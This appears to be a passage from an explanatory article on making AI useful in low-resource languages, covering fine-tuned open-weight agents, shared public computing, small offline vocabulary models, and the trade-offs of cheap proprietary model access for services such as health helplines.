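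Monjur and colleagues trained two open-weight agents on 450 of their web tasks, which improved the agents' performance on the remaining tasks by around 5%. The gains were larger in Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic than in English. But the remaining tasks used the same six websites as the training tasks, and an improvement of that size would still leave Llama nearly useless in Amharic.

People still need computers to run open-weight models. Two coalitions of civil-society groups, quoted by the Third World Network, point out that even open models often depend on closed systems for hosting. They want a global facility for public computing that researchers in developing countries could share.

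*Towards Model as a Library* (2026) proposes replacing large models with small offline ones that recognise only a fixed set of words, which speakers of a language would record themselves. The first vocabulary could come from the digital forms with set answers that many organisations already use. These models can't invent answers. They would suit a health worker who fills in forms in a village without internet access, but they couldn't explain a diagnosis. The idea still needs a proper trial because some of the paper's figures are estimates from earlier research.

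### Cheaper proprietary access

Cheap or free access to proprietary models gives people an alternative to open-weight ones, and it has probably reached more people than any other remedy. A small health helpline can also afford the cheapest paid models.

Lower prices don't make the models better in languages other than English, and they don't help a clinic without an internet connection. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, told the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Cheap access also makes services more dependent on the provider, because a service built around a low price has more to lose if the price rises. A health line can limit that risk by testing an open-weight model on the same messages every few months to see how much accuracy it would lose by switching.
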